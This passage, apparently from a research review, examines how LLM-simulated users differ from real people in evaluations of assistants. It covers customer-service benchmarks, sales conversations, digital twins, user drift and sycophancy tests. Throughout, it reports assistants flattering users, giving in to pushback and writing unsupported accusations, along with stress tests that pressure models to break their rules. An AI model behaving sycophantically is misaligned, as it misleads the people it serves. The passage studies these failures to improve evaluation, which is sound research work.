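| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.1 | 40.6 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 44.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 8.1 |
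| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 32.6 | 13.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was almost 17 points below the human score. The index is a poor guide to whether an evaluation will give the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, yet the assistant's success rate with it was as close to the human results as one group of people was to another. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index, but its gap from the human success rate was twice as large. This happens because the gap in success makes up only a sixth of the index and varies less between simulators than the behaviour scores do.

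Claude 3.7 Sonnet's good match may be partly luck. If a simulator makes the assistant's job easier in one way and harder in another, the two errors can cancel out in the success rate, and the match could disappear with a different assistant. A researcher choosing a simulator therefore needs both kinds of evidence. The index also compares averages across customers, so a simulator that reproduced little of the variation between people could still score well.

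Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. Within the GPT family, newer models tended to score higher, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. In the Gemini and Claude families, some newer, more capable models scored well below older ones, as the table shows for Gemini. None of the 31 models is from the latest generation, so this pattern may not hold for current models.

A training experiment gives some support to the same conclusion. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants in conversations with different simulators, then tested the assistants. When the simulator was a model only prompted to play a user, using a larger model made no clear difference to the assistant's results on an automatic test. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a prompted simulator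 won only 51% of comparisons with its untrained version, even though its scores with the simulator had risen. Training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages raised the win rate to 58%. Making this second kind of simulator more than twice as large also helped, raising the assistant's win rate over its untrained version on the automatic test from 68% to 75%.

Prompting a model to act more human also had mixed results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On the 50 tasks, this cut the model's share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it used emotional language less often. The model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

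### Ratings that are too kind

Simulated users sometimes also grade the assistant. GPT-5.1 seems to have overrated the experience of using the assistant, but not the result. Its ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for how human-like the assistant was, and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. But it judged task success slightly more strictly than people did.

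People also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They considered the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is therefore only a difference in how often the assistant reached the database state that the benchmark requires. The ratings suggest that simulated customers would be more satisfied than real ones, but this gap doesn't show that.

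### An error that depends on the task and the person

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also repeated τ-bench with people, using only the shop tasks and GPT-4o as the assistant. They first showed that the score depends on the simulator. Over all 115 tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an assistant could easily mistake this difference for an improvement in the assistant.

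The comparison with people used 18 tasks, selected after running each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. Three tasks came from each possible success rate, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. This selection fixed the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%.

This difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

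The first half of this conclusion is less secure than the second. An assistant that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.7⁵). Some of the tasks labelled 0% therefore probably scored that low by chance, and would have scored higher in a second round with the same simulator. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The assistant averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so a task that scored 60% should, if anything, score slightly higher when repeated. But each level contains only three tasks, so one odd task could have a large effect.

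These difficulty levels are unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues made a small change to the prompt, asking the simulator to limit polite phrases, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. Some would probably have moved even if the tasks had been rerun with the original prompt, because each level depends on only five runs.

The error also differed between groups of participants. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average. It succeeded 39.4% of the time with Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, and only 33.4% with those aged 55 and over. Simulated customers therefore overstated the average only for the second group. The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. However,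 the study can't separate the effects of dialect and race because it recruited only these two combinations.

Both τ-bench studies found lower average success with people than with simulated customers, though in one of them this held for most simulators rather than all. *Lost in Simulation* also found errors in both directions when it broke the results down by task difficulty, but the clearest evidence of a reversal comes from the tasks where chance is most likely to have produced one. The sizes of the errors aren't comparable, because the studies used different assistants and one fixed its simulated average at 50%. Together, the studies make it likely that simulated customers are usually easier to serve than real ones, by an amount that varies with the task, the simulator and the people it stands in for.

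The studies also agree on a likely reason, which is that real customers more often misunderstand or do only part of what the task requires, and the assistant has to handle those mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure. The user alone was responsible in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. The assistant alone was responsible in 24.5% of the human conversations and 48.9% of the simulated ones.

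### Customers who decide not to buy

People in τ-bench studies can't change their minds about what they want, because the researchers give them a goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied customers who were free to refuse. Its data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales assistant and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

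Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of which ended in a payment, and stopped each one at up to three points. At each point, a simulator received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then assigned each real and simulated message to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

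| Stage | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers were about half as resistant as the real ones. For example, where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. But the simulation did not turn non-buyers into buyers, since 4.3% of their messages were at the deciding stage in both the real and the simulated data.

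Chen compared simulated and real customers only at points where the real customer had written a message, and the simulator had to write one at every point. The comparison therefore leaves out real customers who simply stopped replying, so despite its title, the study didn't measure how often simulated customers leave. The results show that simulated customers refuse too rarely, but finding out whether they also stay too long would require full simulated conversations.

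The simulated messages were on average 0.40 stages too far along for non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers. The average for buyers is small partly because their simulated messages were too far along at the first two points and not far enough along at the last, when many real buyers were about to pay. The table also shows that simulated buyers, like simulated non-buyers, considered the offer too often. Chen nevertheless concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly and fails with non-buyers.

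A deeper problem with comparing buyers and non-buyers is that even a perfect simulator would appear to make different errors for the two groups, because it doesn't know who will buy. Suppose that 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. Half now say they are busy (stage 0) and never buy, while the other half ask about the price (stage 3) and later buy. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, so its average stage would be 1.5. It would look 1.5 stages too eager for the non-buyers and 1.5 stages too reluctant for the buyers.

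Chen tried to fix the simulator with a second prompt, which told it that real parents may be uninterested, impatient or evasive. This prompt may have worked much better than Chen suggests, at least on average. The error fell to 0.10 stages for non-buyers and became −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Only 28% of the customers in the full dataset paid, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives an average error of about 0.31 stages with the original prompt and 0.02 with the new one. Chen concludes that the prompt only moved the error from one group to the other, but a good simulator would also produce errors with opposite signs when customers are grouped by what they did later. A fairer test would group them by what they had said so far.

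Another of Chen's results doesn't depend on knowing who will buy. After the assistant made a sales pitch, 45% of real customers' messages were at the considering stage, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The original simulator was therefore most misleading about how customers respond to pressure, and a company using it to compare sales tactics would probably overrate pitching. A simulator from a different model family overstated non-buyers' interest by a similar amount. A second judge model also found the error, but no people checked either judge's labels.

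The simulator produces too few refusals here. Buying less than a simulator predicts isn't a cognitive bias, since a parent who says "no need" may have judged the service correctly.

### Four assistants judged by people and their twins

Kirk and colleagues asked people to judge assistants instead of completing tasks with them. Their 530 participants, from 52 countries, compared four versions of the Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was the standard version. The second had extra training on the pooled preferences of many people, and the third had similar training that also adapted it to the individual participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt. Each person talked to all four in up to four settings, including a controversial topic and their own emotional wellbeing, and ranked them each time.

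GPT-4o then played a digital twin of each participant, based on their demographics, their values and their own description of how an AI should behave. In one version of the experiment, the twin ranked the real person's conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four assistants and ranked those.

The twins closely reproduced the human ranking of the four assistants. The assistants' estimated strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 when the twins read the real conversations, and at 0.98 when they had their own conversations. These correlations rest on only four assistants, so they are less impressive than they look. The twins that read the real conversations also swapped the top two assistants, but people had barely distinguished between those two.

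Individual matches were much worse:

| | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 68.8% |

Both results can be true because a weak signal in each ranking adds up over 1,855 rankings, while many of the errors cancel out. A developer could perhaps rely on the twins to choose between two quite different assistants, but not to learn what a particular person wants. The 32.3% is also a slightly unfair measure of the twins' judgment, because those twins had different conversations from the people they simulated, and an assistant may have done better in one conversation than in the other.

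The twins' manner was far from human. A language model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Seeking a relationship with the assistant | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |

The twins also tended to choose safe, familiar subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

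The assistants' replies were also 0.41 points more sycophantic with twins than with people. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, but when a twin did so, the next reply tended to be slightly less sycophantic. These are correlations within conversations, so they don't prove that one side's behaviour caused the other's. But they show that a simulated conversation can develop differently from a human one, even if the final rankings agree.

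Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o with a simple persona prompt is a basic simulator by current standards. Newer simulators may imitate people's manner better, but the τ-bench results are a reason not to assume so.

### A taste for flattery and a bias towards the first option

People were more likely to rank an assistant first if its replies were more sycophantic, with an odds ratio of 1.18. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

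odds = p / (1 − p).

An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something changes, here when an assistant scores one point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Suppose four assistants each have a 25% chance of coming first. The odds for each are 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. One extra point of sycophancy multiplies an assistant's odds by 1.18, giving 0.39, or a chance of about 28%. Three extra points would raise the chance to about 35%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that sycophancy made no difference.

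This estimate holds the length of the replies and three other traits constant, so it doesn't just reflect a preference for longer answers. The twins had a similar preference for sycophancy, not significantly different from people's. This is one of the few cases in which simulated users reproduced something like a judgment bias in a full conversation. The twins didn't share people's mild preference for assistants that behave like a friend. The odds ratio for that trait was 1.12 for people and about 0.96 for the twins that held their own conversations.

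The twins' judgments also depended heavily on the order in which they saw the assistants. Kirk and colleagues randomised this order, so if it had no effect, the assistant in each position should have ranked first about 25% of the time.

| Ranked best | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Twins that read the person's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Twins that held their own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

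This is position bias, a preference for an option because of where it appears. Among the twins that held their own conversations, the assistant in the first position was about six times as likely to win as the one in the last. If the order had been fixed, four equally good assistants would have looked very different in quality. Randomising the order stopped the bias from favouring any one assistant overall, which helps explain why the group ranking held up. The bias still affected each twin's individual ranking, which is probably one reason the twins matched their own people so poorly.

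The twins' position bias was much stronger than people's and in the opposite direction. People slightly favoured the last position, perhaps because they saw the four assistants side by side on a screen, while the twins read the conversations one after another as text. Reducing the twins' bias to the size of people's would therefore not correct its direction.

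## Whether simulated users make alignment evaluations understate or overstate risk

The same flaw in a simulator can make one assistant look safer than it is and another look more dangerous, depending on how often each assistant fails with different kinds of user.

### Expected harm across a population

Suppose an evaluation tests whether an assistant exploits anchored users. The expected harm, measured as the share of users the assistant fails, is

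H = Σ p(b) f(b),

where b is the strength of a user's bias, p(b) is the share of users with that strength, and f(b) is the assistant's failure rate with them. If some failures do more damage than others, each term also needs a weight for the damage.

Suppose every real user has an anchoring strength of 0.5, while half the simulated users have a strength of 0 and the other half 1. The average is 0.5 in both groups.

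| Assistant | Failure rate with real users | Failure rate with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when the strength is above 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| Fails when the strength is above 0.8 | 0% | 50% |

The simulator gives both assistants the same risk score, although the first harms everyone and the second harms nobody. That score understates the first assistant's risk by half and overstates the second's.

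These simulated users resemble gpt-oss-120B, whose anchoring is all-or-nothing. Simulated users who vary too little can also make an evaluation understate or overstate risk. If 80% of people have a bias strength of 0.25 and 20% have a strength of 1, the average is 0.4. Either assistant in the table would fail 20% of these people. If every simulated user had a strength of 0.4, the first assistant would fail all of them and the second would fail none. Matching the average is enough to get the failure rate right only if that rate rises in a straight line with the strength of the bias.

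Even a simulated user with the right strength of bias may be easier or harder to serve than a real one, for instance because it reveals more. The total error therefore has two parts:

H_sim − H_real = Σ [p_sim(b) − p(b)] f(b) + Σ p_sim(b) [f_sim(b) − f(b)].

The first part comes from simulating the wrong mix of users, and the second comes from the assistant doing better or worse with simulated users than with real people who have the same bias. None of the studies described here measured both parts for a cognitive bias, so the evidence on whether evaluations understate or overstate risk is indirect.

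### How cooperative users hide failures

There is fairly strong evidence that simulated users make evaluations understate risk when the assistant's job is to help the user with a task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the customer-service assistant did better with most simulated customers than with real people. Seshadri and colleagues, however, found errors in both directions. The gap between simulated and real users was larger in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, where simulated patients were far better than real participants at naming a relevant condition.

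Simulated users also praise assistants too much. Liu and colleagues sorted users' feedback in 1,000 real conversations and their simulated counterparts into categories such as praise, complaints and requests to try again. The total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of feedback was between 0.25 and 0.45 for the six prompted simulators. It was 0.07 for a simulator trained on real users' messages, though its training data came from one of the two collections used in the test. When simulated users give so much praise, evaluators have few chances to see how an assistant handles a dissatisfied user. For example, a sycophancy test can't measure whether an assistant would take back a correction under pressure if the simulated user thanks it for the correction.

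The simulated users also asked for how-to advice more often, whereas real users mostly wanted information or finished text. This difference could cause evaluations to miss the most serious sycophancy. On the four-point scale used by Pulipaka and colleagues, an assistant scores at most 2 for merely agreeing with the user's side of a dispute, but it can score 3 or 4 for putting an unsupported accusation into a letter the user can send.

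Simulated users who know too much can correct an assistant's mistakes when real users would not. In Huang's study, when the assistant endorsed a mistaken position, the simulator built on GPT-6 Luna objected more than half the time, while real users rarely did. Such a simulator would often correct a flattering assistant, so an evaluation that scored only the assistant's final answer might miss the flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the worst reply in the conversation.

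### How stubborn or caricatured users exaggerate failures

A simulated user who objects too often gives the assistant too many chances to give in. When an assistant challenged the user, Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing the user objected 50% of the time, while real users objected about 21% of the time. If an assistant gave in to 40% of objections, it would give in after 20% of its challenges to these simulated users and about 8% of its challenges to real ones.

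This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because an assistant that gives in is sycophantic only if it was right. Luna pushed back against correct challenges about as often as real users did, so most of its excess pushback came when the assistant was wrong. Huang concludes that a user simulated by a GPT model mainly tests an assistant's fact-checking, not whether it can hold a position under social pressure. Sonnet 5.5 also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong, so its overall rate overstates the pressure it puts on a correct assistant.

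Conversations that go on too long can also inflate failure rates. Every simulated user in FIGS sends five messages. With the assistants' ordinary instructions, 6% of the sycophancy failures the judge quoted were in the first reply and 57% were in the last two. The judge quoted the clearest failure, so some failures may have begun earlier. A real user who left after three messages would not see the last two replies. Zhou and colleagues found that their standard simulator wrote more messages per session than real users did, so cutting its sessions short made it look more realistic on some measures, even though it then stopped too early to check the work.

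The evidence on exaggerated bias is less direct. A prompt that names a bias can make a simulated user much more biased than people are, and gpt-oss-120B's estimates of invented quantities nearly matched the anchor. But none of these studies measured how much such exaggeration raises an assistant's failure rate.

Cooperative simulated users can also make an evaluation overstate risk if it tests persuasion. Chen argues that simulated customers stay willing to engage when the real customers they represent become less willing. A test of whether the assistant could pressure people into buying might therefore make it look too persuasive. Chen also argues that the error is concentrated in the people who lose interest, which makes it more than a general excess of politeness. If so, subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result would not correct it.

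### Ranking assistants and estimating a rate of harm

A developer choosing between two assistants needs to know which is safer, while a regulator may need to know how many people one of them will harm. Simulated users are usually better for answering the developer's question, because an assistant that fails less often than another at every strength of bias will also fail less often overall, whatever the mix of users.

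Simulating the wrong share of strongly biased users can reverse the safety ranking of two assistants if each is safer for a different group. Suppose assistant A fails 10% of weakly biased users and 60% of strongly biased ones, while assistant B fails 30% of both groups. If 20% of real users are strongly biased, A fails 20% of real users overall and is safer than B. If half the simulated users are strongly biased, A fails 35% of all simulated users and B looks safer.

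A simulator can rank assistants fairly well without behaving much like real users. Kirk and colleagues' digital twins reproduced people's ranking of four assistants but matched individual preferences poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on things like apps and documents. They scored each agent by how often users accepted its work or ended the session, minus how often users corrected or rejected its work. The simulator that best reproduced the real ranking of agents was not the one that best matched users' overall behaviour, nor the one that best matched individual users' goals and personas. The same judge model labelled both the real and simulated reactions, so its errors could have made the rankings look more alike than they were.

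Rankings are less reliable if the simulator treats the assistants differently. When Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to excuse one agent's mistakes, the agents' scores and ranks shifted, and none of the three existing sets of metrics detected the favouritism. The same favouritism might arise without instruction if the simulator is more lenient towards assistants from its own model family.

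Personas based on real conversations can instead make a new agent look worse than it is. If the real user was unhappy with the original agent, the persona may describe them as habitually critical. The simulated user will then keep complaining even when the new agent does everything they asked for.

### What happens when the simulator changes

Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of the FIGS benchmark with three different simulators to test how much their results depend on the choice of simulator. They used 100 scenarios for sycophancy and 100 for what they call calibrated validation, which an assistant fails if it ignores or distorts the user's feelings or overrides their choices. The assistants had ordinary instructions in the sycophancy scenarios, but in the validation scenarios they were told to put accuracy first, which tends to make replies colder.

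| Assistant and type of failure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| GLM 5.3, sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, validation | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM 5.3, validation | 10% | 12% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, validation | 40% | 54% | 63% |

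The sycophancy rates barely changed, while the validation failures rose by 21 to 25 points between the weakest simulator and the strongest. The order of the assistants stayed the same throughout, and the gaps between them changed little. This is good evidence that comparisons between assistants can stay stable across simulators even when failure rates change. But it covers only three assistants, and with 100 scenarios per result, small gaps are uncertain.

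In 28 reviewed scenarios, the DeepSeek assistant passed with the weakest simulator but failed with the strongest, GPT-6 Astra. These cases suggest why validation failures rose. GPT-6 Astra raised the personal stakes, repeated painful feelings over several messages and pressed the assistant for blunt verdicts on people. The weakest simulator asked more analytical questions, which a cold but accurate assistant can answer well.

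The sycophancy rates may have been stable because all three simulators followed the same plan for the user's five messages in each scenario. They were also instructed not to back down just because the assistant sounded confident. Their wording differed, but the pressure came mostly from the plan. If real users apply less pressure than the plan calls for, all three simulators will overstate sycophancy by a similar amount.

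More generally, simulators can agree with one another and still be wrong about people. Suppose three simulators are given the story of the man who promised to cover any damage to his car, and all three always mention the promise. The assistant will get the same good score with each. Adding a fourth simulator of the same kind won't reveal the assistant's problem with real users who leave the promise out. Such shared errors can be large. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) studied six models simulating survey respondents and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six.

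Disagreement between simulators is more informative, because at most one of the DeepSeek assistant's validation failure rates with the three simulators (17%, 25% and 42%) can match its rate with real users. Pulipaka and colleagues think their standard simulator probably understates validation failures, since they found more with a stronger one. That would follow if stronger simulators behaved more like people, but in the τ-bench results they often didn't. Real users might share their feelings less openly than any of the three simulators, in which case even 17% would be too high.

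### User drift

Simulated users can also become different people depending on which assistant they talk to. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, two AI health coaches are tested with the same persona, a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The persona doesn't specify how fit the man is, so the model playing him infers it from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other.

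In an experiment with people, random assignment gives each coach a similar mix of athletes and inactive people, and the coach can't change how much someone exercised last year. But a language model learned from text in which athletes have more technical conversations about exercise, so a technical conversation makes it more likely to simulate an athlete. Randomly assigning coaches to simulated users can therefore produce results like those of an observational study in which people chose their own coach.

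In symbols, let L be the persona, X the traits it leaves out, A the experimental condition and Y the user's response. With real people, the average response under condition a is

Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] P(X = x | L),

summed over the possible values x of the missing traits. With simulated users it is

Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] P(X = x | A = a, L).

The only difference is that the mix of traits now depends on the condition.

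Suppose serious athletes rate any health coach 6 out of 10, inactive people rate any coach 8, and each group makes up half the population. Both coaches would average 7 with real people. If 80% of the technical coach's simulated users become athletes but only 20% of the other coach's do, the averages are 6.4 and 7.6. The technical coach looks 1.2 points worse, although real people would rate the two equally. If it were actually 1.2 points better for everyone, the two coaches would appear equal. User drift can therefore create an effect, hide one, or make it look larger or smaller.

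An anchoring test could have the same problem. A simulated buyer who hears that a used bicycle costs $300 might become a keen cyclist with a large budget, while one who hears $100 might become a student looking for a bargain. Their estimates would then differ partly because they are different buyers, and the anchoring index would be too high.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about negative controls, which are traits the experiment shouldn't change, such as race, citizenship and political party. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another. They calculated the total variation distance between the answers under the two conditions. Without drift, any distance should come only from random variation.

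This test used six models and personas that gave only age and sex. In a survey experiment, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority and answered a question about illegal immigration. In the other experiments, an assistant discussed a book or film in a positively or negatively biased way, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

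Most models showed substantial drift. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the survey but very little when discussing films. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. The survey results don't fit this idea, although the film results do.

Two features of the test could make drift look larger than it is. First, each persona had a limited number of trials, so the distance will rarely be zero even without drift. If a simulated user gave each of two answers half the time, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10 with the 30 trials used for most models, and about 0.25 with the five used for Gemini 3 Flash. Second, real people might also change their answers to some of the survey's control questions. For example, a statement about border security might make someone give terrorism a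 higher priority without changing who they are. A change in race or citizenship is much clearer evidence of drift.

The remedy is to put the relevant traits into the persona. The researchers asked simulated users in both conditions about further traits, such as religion. For each persona, they picked an answer at random from both conditions combined, added it to the persona and reran both conditions. They repeated this with two new traits at a time, starting with demographics and then using questions about the topic itself.

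In the survey, adding traits to the personas eventually reduced drift, but the effect depended on which traits were added. For several models, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift. It fell once the personas included religion, and fell further with relevant details, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. In the book and film experiments, the same approach worked well for Gemma-4-31B but did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

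The estimated effects of the statements and recommendations also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. But the study had no human results for comparison, so the settled estimates could still be wrong. Making the two conditions comparable doesn't make the simulated users representative, and some traits became more or less common in both conditions as the personas grew.

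The persona for the bicycle test should state the buyer's budget, knowledge of bicycles and any price they already have in mind. Designers should leave the buyer's final estimate open, since the anchor is supposed to change it.

### Measuring harm to biased users

Sycophancy scores measure only the assistant's replies, but the harm to a biased user also depends on what the user does afterwards. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that look beyond the replies. The title refers to a Disney film in which an enchanted broom, ordered to fetch water, keeps going until the house floods. The researchers see a similar problem when an assistant treats a vague request as a finished plan and makes decisions the user hasn't yet thought through.

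The first measure is for anchoring, in the broad sense that the assistant's early suggestions limit the user's later thinking:

M_anchor = Σ w_t × sim(z, y_t).

Here y_t is the assistant's output at turn t, z is the user's final piece of work, sim measures how similar y_t and z are in meaning, and w_t is the weight given to turn t. A high score shows that the user's work resembles the assistant's suggestions, but not that the suggestions caused the resemblance. The user may have already had the same idea, or the suggestion may have been the best one available. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying the first suggestion, as anchoring experiments do with numbers.

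The second measure is for premature execution, in which the assistant carries out a request before the user knows what they want:

M_prem = Σ e_t × (1 − c_t) × B_t.

Each turn adds e_t × (1 − c_t) × B_t to the measured harm, where e_t is how firmly the assistant commits to a particular result, c_t is how clear the user's goal is (both from 0 to 1), and B_t is the amount of revision that follows. If an assistant writes a complete essay (e = 0.9) for someone with only a vague idea (c = 0.2), who then needs five rounds of revision, that turn adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. If the user's goal had been clear (c = 0.9), the same turn would have added 0.45. A simulated user with a complete description of the task starts with a clear goal, so testing with such users would probably understate the harm to real users who are still making up their minds.

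False satisfaction is the fall in a user's satisfaction after the conversation:

M_false = max(s_end − s_later, 0).

Suppose a user rates a letter to their sister 9 out of 10 when the assistant writes it, but 4 a month later because it made the quarrel worse. Their score is the difference between the two ratings, 5. Simulated users can't replace people in this measurement unless the simulation includes what happens to them after the conversation.

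Jo and colleagues present these as proposals and don't report human baselines for them. They see simulated users as a promising way to run such tests at scale, if simulators can realistically reproduce traits such as uncertainty and impatience.

### Stress tests and estimates of prevalence

Some evaluations deliberately use difficult simulated users, whereas much of this criticism assumes that simulated users should be typical. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, social pressure and attempts to make the model break its rules. They argue that learning how a model behaves requires testing it when good behaviour has a drawback, such as when honesty means disappointing the user.

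Testing with simulated difficult users is the most efficient way to find rare failures. Suppose one user in 10,000 would persuade an assistant to support a dangerous delusion. A random sample of 500 realistic users would have about a 95% chance of including no such user, yet a service with 10 million users would have about 1,000 of them. A test that simulates such users could find the failure in a few conversations.

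Stress-test failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Petrova and Burden's best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, missed the pass mark in 10% of scenarios, but many of the scenarios apply more pressure only if the model has already shown some weakness. Human raters gave the scenarios an average of 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, the lowest of five ratings. Petrova and Burden attribute this to the deliberate attacks they included, which they consider essential.

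FIGS also selects for difficulty. For each combination of topic, rule and severity, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two scenarios. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. If the model failed 30% of all the candidates, it would have failed 51% (1 − 0.7²) of the scenarios they kept. On a second run, its failure rate on the kept scenarios would be between 30% and 51%, depending on how many of the first failures were due to chance.

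The mix of topics also affects the overall sycophancy rate. Across eight assistants with ordinary instructions, the rate averaged 57% in scenarios about family and friends and 30% in those about science and technology. A service that people use mainly for technical questions would probably have a lower overall rate than the benchmark, even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic.

The expected-harm formula shows how a stress test can help estimate how common failures are. Suppose an assistant fails 60% of very persistent users and 2% of everyone else. If 3% of real users are very persistent, the overall failure rate is 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 3.7%. A stress test can measure the 60% failure rate, but estimating the 3% share of very persistent users requires data on real users.

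A stress test still needs users who are difficult in the ways real people are. The most forceful users are not always the most dangerous for an assistant. The man who calmly asks for a letter to his sister, without mentioning his promise, puts no pressure on the assistant. An assistant could resist five rounds of argument from a hostile user and still write that letter without asking what he and his sister had agreed.

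## Making simulated users behave more like people

Most attempts to make simulated users more human have improved how they write, but there is less evidence on how they judge, react and leave things out. Designers can change the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it generates text, retrain its weights (the numbers set during training) or combine several simulators.

| Method | What it adjusts | Human data it needs | Match with the best evidence of improvement |
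|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of real users | Prompt | Each user's past conversations | Level of writing and conversational habits |
| Bias settings | Prompt, internal activity or weights | A human baseline, to choose the right setting | None shown against people |
| Steering towards the user's role | Internal activity | Real conversations | Level of a few behaviours |
| Training on users' messages | Weights | Many real conversations | Level of several habits, and sensitivity to bad service |
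| Training on experiments | Weights | Individual answers from many experiments | Level and spread of answers |
| Mixing simulators | Share of each simulator | Real behaviour to compare with | Spread |

Simpler prompt changes have had limited success. Example replies and an instruction to ignore outside knowledge only partly fixed Huang's simulator. Adding traits to personas can reduce user drift without making the simulated users representative.

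### Profiles taken from real users

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 user profiles from the WildChat conversations. GPT-4o read each user's messages and wrote up to 15 commands for the simulator based on their habits, with quoted examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with the example "hmm i think the older people". The profiles also include age, education and other personal details where the conversations reveal them.

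To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o replay 600 real conversations, once with only the user's goal and once with the profile as well. A judge model then compared each replay with the original on five aspects of the user's behaviour. The average match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. The gain was larger on four of the aspects (personality, writing style, pacing and how the user gives information), where the average rose from about 7% to 33%. The fifth, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile.

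Part of this gain may come from overlap between the profiles and the test. In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile drew at least partly on the conversation the simulator had to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations of that conversation from the profiles but kept the commands. If someone asked for more examples in the test conversation, the profile might still include a command to ask for more examples. Analyzing only the 70 cases with profiles built entirely from other conversations would avoid this overlap.

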